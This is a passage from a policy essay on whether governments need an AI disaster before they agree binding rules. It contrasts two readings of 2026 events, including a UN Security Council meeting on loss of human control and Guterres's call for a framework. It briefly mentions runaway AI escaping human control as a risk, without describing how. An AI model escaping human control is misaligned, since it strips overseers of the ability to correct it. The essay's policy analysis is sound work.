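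*Warning shots: a theory* offers a different reason to think that a disaster is unnecessary. It argues that politicians should take runaway AI as seriously as a possible war because, unlike most disasters, it could kill them too. As a precedent, it points out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before they had seen one explode. That is true, but those governments responded by building the weapons. After the Second World War, both superpowers said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but could not agree on how. Leaders who fear for their own lives may want a treaty, or they may want to be the first to control the technology.

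### Two readings of 2026

People who think governments can act without a disaster can point to 2026, when incidents that killed nobody seem to have prompted a good deal of action. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The September statement on human control cited the attack on Hugging Face. In Barbados, Guterres said countries had a responsibility to take such warnings seriously and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Other examples are the US-China incident channel and Australia's planned regulator.

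Someone who believes that only a disaster will bring states together can say that in the same year states talked a lot but took on no new obligations to each other. The American government still opposes global regulation of AI, the talks on autonomous weapons ended in another delay, and the US-China channel doesn't limit what either country builds.

The first reading is right that officials paid attention to AI before people died, and the second is right that this attention has not yet led to binding rules. But a larger disaster would not necessarily do better. It might weaken American opposition to a treaty, or it might strengthen the argument for keeping the technology in American hands. A disaster could not supply a draft that sets out what states must do and how others would check that they comply, but governments can start writing one now. If Guterres's framework still has no text in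 November 2027, after another year of incidents, the case that small warnings are enough will look much weaker.
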